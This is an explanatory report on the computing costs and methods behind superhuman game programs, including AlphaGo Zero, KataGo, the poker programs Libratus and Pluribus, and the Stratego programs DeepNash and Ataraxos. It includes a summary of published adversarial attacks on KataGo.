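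The ratings below come from DeepMind's own tests. They use the same scale as the table above, but Go ratings cannot be compared with chess ratings.

| Version | Notable result | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, single machine (2015) | Won 494 of 495 games against other programs | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (2015) | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
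| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 48 TPUs in many machines | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs in one machine | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs in one machine | 5185 |

Published accounts disagree about the hardware AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, but those figures come from the January 2016 paper, which describes the version that played Fan Hui. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label that program version 13 and the one that played Lee version 18. The Economist gives 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, the same as the largest setup in the paper's hardware tests.

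The figure of 48 TPUs is the most reliable because DeepMind gave it for the program that played the match. It appears in the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). Reporters could not have known about the TPUs in March 2016 because Google did not announce them until May, when *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) confirmed that they had powered AlphaGo against Lee.

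The move to TPUs saved power, but it probably didn't reduce computation. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) shows the Lee version using about 10,000 watts, roughly a quarter of what the 2015 cluster used. Jouppi claimed that TPUs delivered about ten times as much performance per watt. If that held for Go, the Lee version could do about two and a half times as much computation as the cluster. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says that the computing power in the two matches was about the same.

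The large drop in computing power came with Master. It used a tenth as much as the Lee version, according to an Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. This is consistent with the fall from 48 TPUs to 4.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned without human games. Its training repeated a loop:

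1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of simulations that each move received and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those shares and its value estimate comes closer to the result.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

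The third step minimises this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value estimate, π(a) is the share of simulations for move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The last term discourages large weights θ, and k is a small constant.

The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search spends 40% of its simulations there, training pushes the probability towards 40%. The next search then starts with a better guess and can look further along that line. The network gradually learns conclusions that previously required a search, so computation during training replaces some of the computation during play. Jones later measured this trade-off in Hex.

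To make the program try unfamiliar moves, the developers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also chose moves at random, in proportion to how many simulations each had received, instead of always picking the move with the most.

### Why four TPUs were enough

AlphaGo Zero used one network with separate outputs for moves and value, so a single calculation did the work of two networks. It also used residual layers, which add their input to their output, so each group of layers has to learn only a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero had no playouts, so it didn't need extra processors to run them. But Master used playouts and also ran on four TPUs, so removing playouts cannot explain the drop from 48 TPUs.

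Judging by the layer sizes, evaluating a position took about 5 billion multiplications with the two networks in AlphaGo Lee and about 17 billion with the final AlphaGo Zero network. The reduction in hardware must have come from getting more playing strength out of each evaluation. Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3055, within 100 points of the 2015 cluster.

To test how much network design mattered, DeepMind trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Residual layers added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Silver and colleagues say the second gain came partly from speed, but mainly because the shared layers had to learn features useful for both tasks. Games between such similar programs probably exaggerate both gains.

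To compare the training methods, DeepMind separately trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played the exact program that had beaten Lee, with two hours per side as in the original match. It won all 100 games using a twelfth as many TPUs. A later version, with a network twice as deep and 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11 in a match where both programs used four TPUs.

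### The computation needed for training

The computation AlphaGo needed to play fell sharply within two years, but training still took a large amount of hardware. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, which Scientific American mistakenly reported as training hardware. Adjusting the network's weights took 64 GPUs, and the self-play games required far more computation.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. Assuming an average of 200 moves per game, about 1,500 games must have been running at any time. If each game had a four-TPU machine like the one used in the matches, the run used about 6,000 TPUs, similar to the 5,000 that later generated AlphaZero's training games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, compares the experiment's power consumption to that of 12,760 human brains, or about 255 kilowatts at 20 watts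 per brain. The 40-day run used a larger network and produced 29 million games, about six times as many as the three-day run.

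## KataGo and superhuman Go on one consumer GPU

Training AlphaGo Zero probably took thousands of TPUs. In 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo, a free Go program trained on fewer than 30 GPUs. It now runs on home computers, where it can search enough positions with one graphics card to beat professionals. It can still lose badly to much weaker opponents that exploit its weaknesses.

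### What it cost to train a Go program

After DeepMind described its method, other groups tried to reproduce it. Facebook built ELF OpenGo on its own GPUs, and the volunteers behind Leela Zero pooled their home computers for several years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares his training run with those of DeepMind and Facebook:

| Program | Chips | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
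| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | about 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

A TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of computation. Google built its first TPUs to run trained networks using short whole numbers, while Nvidia's V100 is a later data-centre chip that also works with fractions. The table therefore can't show whether AlphaZero's run used less computation than ELF's. ELF and KataGo used the same kind of GPU, so their totals are comparable, and KataGo's is about one-fiftieth of ELF's.

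Software also affects how much a GPU does in an hour. For example, Leela Zero became faster on the same cards when its developers added batching, according to gcp in *Leela Zero 0.17 + AutoGTP v18*. Wu therefore made a second comparison based on the number of network evaluations. He assumed the computation per evaluation was proportional to b × c², where b is the number of blocks of layers and c is the number of channels, the values the network keeps for each point on the board. This comparison also gave a factor of about 50.

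KataGo saved computation partly by starting with a small network and moving to larger ones during training, as Leela Zero had. Its first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and its last had 20 blocks and 256 channels. Evaluating a position with the first took about 1/24 as much computation as with the last.

KataGo was modestly stronger than ELF. It won 60% to 64% of the games in three 400-game matches, a lead of 69 to 96 rating points.

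Wu also estimates that KataGo's training was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero's, but that figure is rougher. Bugs had slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, and the project later used games played by ELF networks, whose computing Wu did not count. Leela Zero's final network was also twice as deep as ELF's or KataGo's, which gave it an advantage because the comparison allowed every program the same number of simulations per move.

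### How KataGo saved computation

Each self-play game provides training data for the network's move predictions on every turn, but only one result for its estimate of who is winning. Many quick games would therefore be best for the estimate, but the move predictions need long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the network's first guess and so teaches it little.

KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of turns and a short one on the rest, and it trains only on positions with a full search. At first, a full search had 600 simulations and a short one had 100. This averaged 225 per move, so KataGo could finish about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 simulations on every move.

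The second technique concerns unfamiliar moves. AlphaZero's random noise draws the search towards them, but if the network's first evaluation of such a move is poor, the search may abandon it too early. KataGo gives every move it tries a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after adding the noise, and N is the total number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 2% gets about 5 of the first 600 simulations. Most such moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the forced simulations before training unless the search found that the move was good. This keeps the network from learning to suggest bad moves.

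Wu also designed the network to share information across the whole board at once. In each convolutional layer of AlphaZero's network, a point receives information only from nearby points, so information may need 18 layers to cross the board. Go players often have to consider distant areas at the same time. In a ko fight, for example, a player who wants to recapture a stone must first make a threat elsewhere. Two or three of KataGo's blocks calculate the average and maximum of certain channels over the whole board and pass the results to every point. In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says this was one of the first things he tried.

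Training KataGo also takes less computation because its network learns to predict more than the winner. The result of a game alone doesn't identify which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and the owner of each of the 361 points, so a mistake in one corner produces a correction for that corner. It predicts the opponent's next move as well. The ownership and reply predictions speed up learning, but the program doesn't use them to choose its moves.

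Wu also gave KataGo some facts about Go that AlphaZero had to learn. KataGo's inputs mark groups with few liberties (adjacent empty points), stones that the opponent can capture through a sequence of forced moves called a ladder, and areas that are safe from capture.

To measure each technique, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training without it:

| Technique removed | Rating points lost | Extra training needed |
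|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | 87 | × 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and their removal before training | 53 | × 1.25 |
| Whole-board information | 176 | × 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | × 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | × 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts at the end of games | 161 | × 1.55 |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five between KataGo and ELF unexplained. Wu suspects the short runs understate the savings, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in software, but he lacked the resources to repeat ELF's training and check.

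Wu classes the first four techniques as general and the last two as specific to Go. By his figures, the general ones made training about 3.6 times as efficient and the Go-specific ones about 2.6 times. The division isn't strict, because a program for another game could also predict the parts that make up that game's final result. A general technique also might not save as much computation in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more games may be the best use of computation in Go, while chess may benefit more from searching additional positions.

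In the interview, Wu explains that so much was left to gain because DeepMind had kept its method simple to show that it worked without special adjustments, and for a while other programmers took this to mean that adjustments didn't help.

### KataGo since 2019

KataGo's 2019 run needed 1.4 GPU-years of training to pass ELF. By 2022 its networks had been trained for over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 41 GPU-years, 29 times as much as the 2019 run. Volunteers have supplied the computation since November 2020. By autumn 2026, 1,520 of them had contributed more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's training website.

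Better designs have also made KataGo stronger without faster hardware. In 2021, version 1.9.0 gained about 75 rating points by searching better with the same network, Wu reported in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* under the online alias lightvector. A new network design in January 2023 was about as strong as the previous 60-block networks and was expected to run faster.

The 2025 releases made smaller changes, including support for boards up to 50×50. In March 2026 an outside researcher released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's existing games, using a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Version 1.17.0 followed in July with the first official transformer networks, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August. By mid-September the developers suspected that training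 problems were still holding the new networks back.

### How much search it needs

KataGo's developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulations the program runs for a move. At one visit, it relies on its neural network alone. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a network from the end of 2023.

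A weaker network needs far more visits to reach superhuman strength. The same team trained its own transformer for Go, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, puts it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, 512 times as many as KataGo needs to be superhuman.

KataGo's website suggests that each doubling of speed adds around 150 to 250 rating points, based on games with several hundred visits per move. Ten times the speed would then add about 500 to 830 points, two to three times the gain that Thompson and colleagues estimated across Go programs. KataGo's ratings come only from games between its own networks, which probably exaggerates the effect. The gain per doubling should also shrink in longer searches.

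A consumer GPU reaches 64 visits almost immediately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, or 1,300 per second, for a match in Seoul in July 2026. The only available description of the hardware, in DoNews' automatically generated news brief *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists four RTX 3090 cards, a consumer model from 2020. If that is correct and a variation means a visit, one card would make about 325 visits per second, reaching 64 in a fifth of a second.

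Newer cards are faster. hzyhhzy's *Recent Releases of katagomo* lists about 5,000 visits per second on an RTX 4090 for a version of KataGo that plays gomoku (five in a row). The network has the same design as one of KataGo's large Go networks, though the speed may differ in Go. Even at a tenth of that speed, 64 visits would take about an eighth of a second.

The evidence for phones is indirect. hzyhhzy also made a gomoku network one fiftieth the size of the large one. The small network runs at about 40 visits per second on a single processor thread and may be 400 to 600 points weaker. If speed falls in proportion to size, the large network would run at 0.8 visits per second on that thread and take 80 seconds to reach 64 visits. A professional with five hours for 120 moves has two and a half minutes per move. A phone could therefore plausibly outplay professionals under long time limits, but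 measured Go games on a phone would be better evidence than this calculation.

### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would have given him the advantage.

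Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered one win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need a six-stone handicap. Shin had studied KataGo for months. In the second game he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left fewer chances for complications.

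The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, or about 40 minutes in total for the 245-move first game, and had to stop calculating while he thought.

KataGo was also a reasonable choice for a handicap match. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that KataGo tries to improve its score as well as its chance of winning, so it keeps finding strong moves when far behind, which ELF often fails to do.

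Under these conditions, KataGo's lead over the best human was roughly two stones. Three games are too few to measure it more precisely, and Shin said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

### How weaker programs beat KataGo

Shin needed a handicap to beat KataGo, but a specially trained program can beat it on even terms while playing poor Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how to train such a program. The attacker plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

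The most successful method is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a group that loops around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. Wu thinks the network has learned to judge whether a group will survive using rules of thumb that work for ordinary shapes but fail for loops, which rarely occur in its training games. People can usually learn to recognise the danger from a few examples.

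Extra search doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. The original attack won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network with 4,096 visits per move, 64 times the superhuman threshold, and it still worked when KataGo had 10 million visits per move.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games from positions with loops, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against them. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, with nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other:

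| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | Original cyclic attack | 97% |
| May 2023, after training on loops | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic attack with a larger loop | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 512 | Newly trained cyclic attack | 81% |
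| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches longer.

The defences made attacks harder, especially at high visit counts, but each mainly protected against the attacks used in its training. The team also built a transformer to test whether convolutional layers caused the weakness, and it too lost to cyclic attacks.

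Finding these attacks takes much less computation than KataGo's current training, but still a substantial amount. The new attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the version with nine rounds of defence. But it needed 500 V100 GPU-days of training to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, about as much as Wu's entire 2019 run. Once a program has found an attack, however, a human expert can copy it.

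In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because there are too many possible loops and surrounding groups to cover with examples. KataGo switched to transformers in 2026, after the attacks were published, but Tseng and colleagues' own transformer failed, which suggests that the new design alone won't remove the weakness.

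### Superhuman but not perfect

KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play ordinary Go, but the attacks show that it can still lose to others. They also violate the assumption behind Elo ratings that strength is transitive. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet a novice can learn to defend against the attacker's strategy.

A program can also beat humans without finding the best moves. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests the program against perfect play in endgame puzzles, where a computer can work out the right answer exactly. The paper cites an earlier comparison of this kind in Awari, a board game played with seeds. A database of perfect play showed that the two top Awari programs, which had seemed almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

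The full Go board is far too large for such a database, and even a 7×7 board is probably beyond a rigorous solution today. Wu spent months of GPU time analysing smaller boards with KataGo. On 7×7 it confirmed many of the lines human analysts had worked out and improved on a few. On 9×9 it kept finding refutations of its own moves. Wu then spent several more months training a network only for 9×9, but in many side lines the network still gave one player about a 70% chance of winning, whereas with perfect play each of those positions would be a certain win, loss or draw.

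## Games with hidden information: poker from a supercomputer to one server

Unlike chess and Go, poker hides some of the cards from each player, but strong poker programs also soon needed much less hardware. Libratus, the first program to beat leading specialists at two-player no-limit poker, ran on a supercomputer in January 2017. In June 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game on a single server.

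### Why a poker position has no value of its own

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up), call (match the bet) or raise. In the no-limit version, a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips after the last card, and a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another 100. The opponent must risk 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if one third of such bets are bluffs. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should always fold, and if more often, always call. A bluff risks 100 chips to win 100, so it breaks even if the opponent calls half the time. Neither player can work out the value of bluffing or calling without knowing the other's habits. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up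 no-limit poker* that the value of an action even depends on how often the player chooses it.

A program also can't analyse a situation separately from the rest of the game. To estimate which cards the opponent holds, it has to consider what the opponent would have done earlier with each possible hand. The opponent is making the same estimate about the program. In poker, a player's range is the set of hands they may hold, with the probability of each.

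Most poker programs aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the players alternate seats. A strategy's exploitability is how much it would lose on average to a perfect opponent. Researchers measure exploitability and winnings in milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, or thousandths of the forced bet that starts each hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

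### Learning from regret

Programs can approach an equilibrium through self-play. For each action, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions. Regret matching then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative. In this example, the program updates its strategy after one simulated hand:

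| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret so far | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Probability | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Result of each action, in chips | −50 | +100 | −150 |
| Result minus the average of −80 | +30 | +180 | −70 |
| New regret | 50 | 200 | −10 |
| New probability | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Weighting each result by its probability gives an average of 0.2 × (−50) + 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × (−150) = −80. Raising drops out for now but will return if later hands make its regret positive again.

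Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies this update to every decision in the game. The version that most large poker programs use repeats these steps:

1. The program simulates a hand against itself, using the current probabilities for every player. At first it plays at random.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned, including the further decisions it would have led to.
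3. It updates that player's regrets, then does the same for another player in the next simulated hand.

The alternatives are "counterfactual" because the player didn't choose them. The program can calculate their results because it has every player's strategy during self-play. A player who can't tell two situations apart must choose each action with the same probability in both, so the strategy never depends on cards hidden from that player.

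In a two-player game of this kind, the average of all the strategies the program has used approaches a Nash equilibrium, though the latest strategy may not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the latest strategy can keep shifting from rock to paper to scissors while the average settles near one third for each.

Faster versions of CFR waste less computation. Libratus usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made training about three times as fast. In the early part of its training, Pluribus also gave later rounds more weight than earlier ones. With this weighting, the random first round counts for about 1/500,000 of the total after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1/1,000 in ordinary CFR.

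### Making the game smaller

In 2015 the University of Alberta's program Cepheus used a variant of CFR to calculate a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. That game has between 10^13 and 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit version has more than 10^160, too many for a program to visit them all.

Programmers therefore solved a smaller game that treated similar situations as identical, a technique called abstraction. A program might treat a bet of $101 as one of $100, or a king-high flush as a queen-high flush. For the strategy it computed before play, Libratus sorted the 2.4 billion combinations of cards in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups.

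Abstraction loses details that matter against strong players. Claudico, the program Sandholm's group entered against professionals in 2015, lost by 91 mbb per hand. Abstraction-based programs did far worse against an opponent that knew their strategies. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) cites tests in which four such programs each lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every time.

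### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs overcame this problem within weeks of each other by calculating more detailed strategies during play. DeepStack recalculates its strategy every time it acts. It tracks its own range and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It uses these to run CFR on the next few actions, and a neural network estimates what happens after that.

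Unlike the value network in a Go program, DeepStack's network returns a separate value for every hand each player might hold. Its inputs are the public cards, the size of the pot and both players' ranges. The ranges change with every round of CFR, so DeepStack has to consult the network again each time. If ε is the network's largest error and T the number of rounds, exploitability stays below:

k₁ε + k₂/√T

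Here k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee doesn't cover the program that played humans, because that program considered only a few bet sizes so it could play at a normal pace.

DeepStack took less than five seconds per decision on a single GTX 1080, a consumer GPU. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb per hand. Only 11 of them finished the requested 3,000 hands, and those 11 lost by an estimated 394 mbb per hand, still a very large margin. However, the players were not specialists in the two-player game, and DeepStack was never shown to beat the best earlier programs. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) reports that training DeepStack took more than a million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour).

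Libratus computed a strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. It followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, then usually computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. The new strategy had to leave the opponent about as badly off as the blueprint would, whatever cards the opponent held. Otherwise, the opponent could have exploited the change by playing differently earlier in the hand. At night, Libratus filled gaps in the blueprint, which it selected based on its opponents' bets.

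Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus beat four leading specialists in two-player poker by 147 ± 77 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

### How much computation Libratus used

Published totals for Libratus range from 15 to 25 million core-hours. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gives about 15 million as of just after the match began and says the total would keep rising. PSC, the Pittsburgh centre that ran the supercomputer, reports 19 million for calculating the strategy, but its *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* gives 15 million over two months of development. Communications of the ACM gives about 25 million, "both during play and at night".

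Play during the match can account for little of the difference. Carnegie Mellon University says Libratus used 1,400 cores during play, which would have added only 672,000 core-hours even if they had run nonstop for all 20 days. The nightly work could account for another 10 million, but only if it used much more of the supercomputer. The 15 million figure is the best one to compare with other programs' training because it covers work done before the match.

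Sources variously describe the playing hardware as 1,400 cores, 100 processors or 50 computers. These descriptions would all fit 50 computers with two 14-core processors each.

### Why one value at the edge of the search fails

Libratus searched to the end of each hand so that it didn't have to estimate the value of unfinished ones, but this took too much computation in the early rounds. DeepStack could stop its search early, but its network took a lot of computation to train. Brown and colleagues found a way to stop early that required less computation.

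They illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The table shows the program's score for each pair of choices:

| Program's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, each of the program's choices scores 0 on average. Suppose the program chooses first, in secret, and searches only its own move. If it scores each move by assuming the opponent will reply with the best strategy, all three score 0, and it may play rock every time. The opponent can then switch to paper and win a point in every game.

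Brown and colleagues' depth-limited search instead lets the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. Here the options could be always rock, always paper and always scissors, and the opponent has to pick one without seeing the program's move. If the program plays each move a third of the time, the opponent picks rock and wins a third of a point per game. Only the 40-40-20 mix leaves the opponent with no profitable choice, so the search finds the right strategy.

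In poker the opponent has far too many possible strategies to list, but a few varied ones work well because the opponent can choose a different one in each situation they can recognise. With ten strategies and 100 such situations, there are 10^100 combinations. For the second betting round, the program uses four strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

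Brown and colleagues tested the method on a shortened form of hold'em for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. They gave the program a bet size it had not prepared for. With a single value at the edge of the search, it did worse than an older program that rounded the bet to a familiar size. With 16 values, it did almost as well as if it had prepared for the bet. Searching to the end of the game would have meant solving a problem about 10,000 times larger.

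### Modicum: poker on a four-core processor

Modicum, the program Brown and colleagues built with this method, used 700 core-hours to prepare its blueprint. A computer with four cores could do that in about a week. In play it needed four cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and an average of 20 seconds for a whole hand. Its opponents were Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the winners of the 2016 and 2018 computer poker competitions:

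| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand) | Against Slumbot (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value at the edge | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several strategies at the edge | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Most of the gain against Baby Tartanian8 came from searching at all, but only the version with several strategies won.

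Baby Tartanian8 needed about 2 million core-hours of training, nearly 3,000 times as many as Modicum. The two programs played the same game against each other, so this is the clearest measure of the saving in poker. Part of the saving came from moving work from training to play. Baby Tartanian8 only looked up its moves in a stored table, while Modicum computed for 20 seconds per hand on four cores. At that rate, Modicum would have to play about 90 million hands to use up the computation it had saved in training.

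Modicum never played humans, and Brown and colleagues thought it was probably weaker than Libratus. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, about ten times Modicum's margin.

### Pluribus

Pluribus extended the method to six players. It computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that this would cost about $144 at cloud companies' discounted rate for spare capacity. At the same rate, Libratus's 15 million core-hours would cost about $174,000.

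Pluribus follows its blueprint in the first betting round and usually searches after that. Where each search stops, it assumes every remaining player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. Before acting, Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, then takes the action for the hand it has. This keeps its bets from revealing its cards. It ran on two server processors with 28 cores in total and used less than 128 gigabytes of memory. That was still more than an ordinary home computer had. When it played against copies of itself, it took about 20 seconds per hand, roughly half the time professionals take.

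In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won by 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25, so a program that only broke even would have had about a 3% chance of doing this well. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15. These figures are corrected for some of the luck in the cards. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than its opponents, but they give only a rough estimate of its lead.

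| Program | Game | Training, in core-hours | Hardware during play | Opponents | Margin, in mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | Over 1 million | 1 consumer GPU | 33 professionals, 44,852 hands | 492 |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | About 15 million | 100 processors | 4 specialists, 120,000 hands | 147 |
| Modicum | Two-player no-limit | 700 | 1 four-core processor | 2 programs | 6 and 11 |
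| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 | 2 processors | 13 professionals, five at a time, 10,000 hands | 48 |

Pluribus used about 1/1,200 of Libratus's training computation, but the programs were built for different tasks. Libratus was designed to find a strategy that no opponent could beat over time. With more than two players, CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and playing one wouldn't guarantee that a player wouldn't lose over time. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which players choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. But if each player picks a point from a different arrangement, the players probably won't be evenly spaced, and some could have done better by choosing another point.

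Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal for Pluribus of consistently beating strong humans. The professionals found no lasting weakness in 12 days, but that is weaker evidence than a bound on exploitability. Outsiders could not look for weaknesses themselves because Brown and Sandholm kept the code private to avoid harming commercial poker.

### Stratego, with far more to hide

A hold'em player can have 1,326 different pairs of private cards, few enough for a program to consider them all. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The search methods developed for poker require too much computation with so many possibilities.

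DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) did not use search. It learned through self-play, with an adjustment that kept it from circling an equilibrium without reaching it. On the website Gravon, it won 42 of 50 games and placed among the top three players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that these results overstated its strength, because most strong players had already left the site and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

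Sokota and colleagues built their own program, Ataraxos. One of its networks arranges the pieces, another chooses moves and a third estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Early in training, the program makes large changes to its strategy, while a strong pull towards random play keeps it from cycling through the same strategies. Both the changes and the pull shrink as training continues.

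Before each move, Ataraxos generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces and simulates up to 40 plies from them. It then adjusts its move probabilities much as it would in training, but only for the current decision. A penalty keeps the adjusted strategy close to the original one. Without the penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it had without search. The simulated opponent plays like Ataraxos, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against Ataraxos. The search with one fixed value fails in rock-paper-scissors for a similar reason.

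Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The format favoured Niemeijer because he had time to look for weaknesses between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

The two programs' training differed greatly in scale:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
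|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week and 4 for four days |
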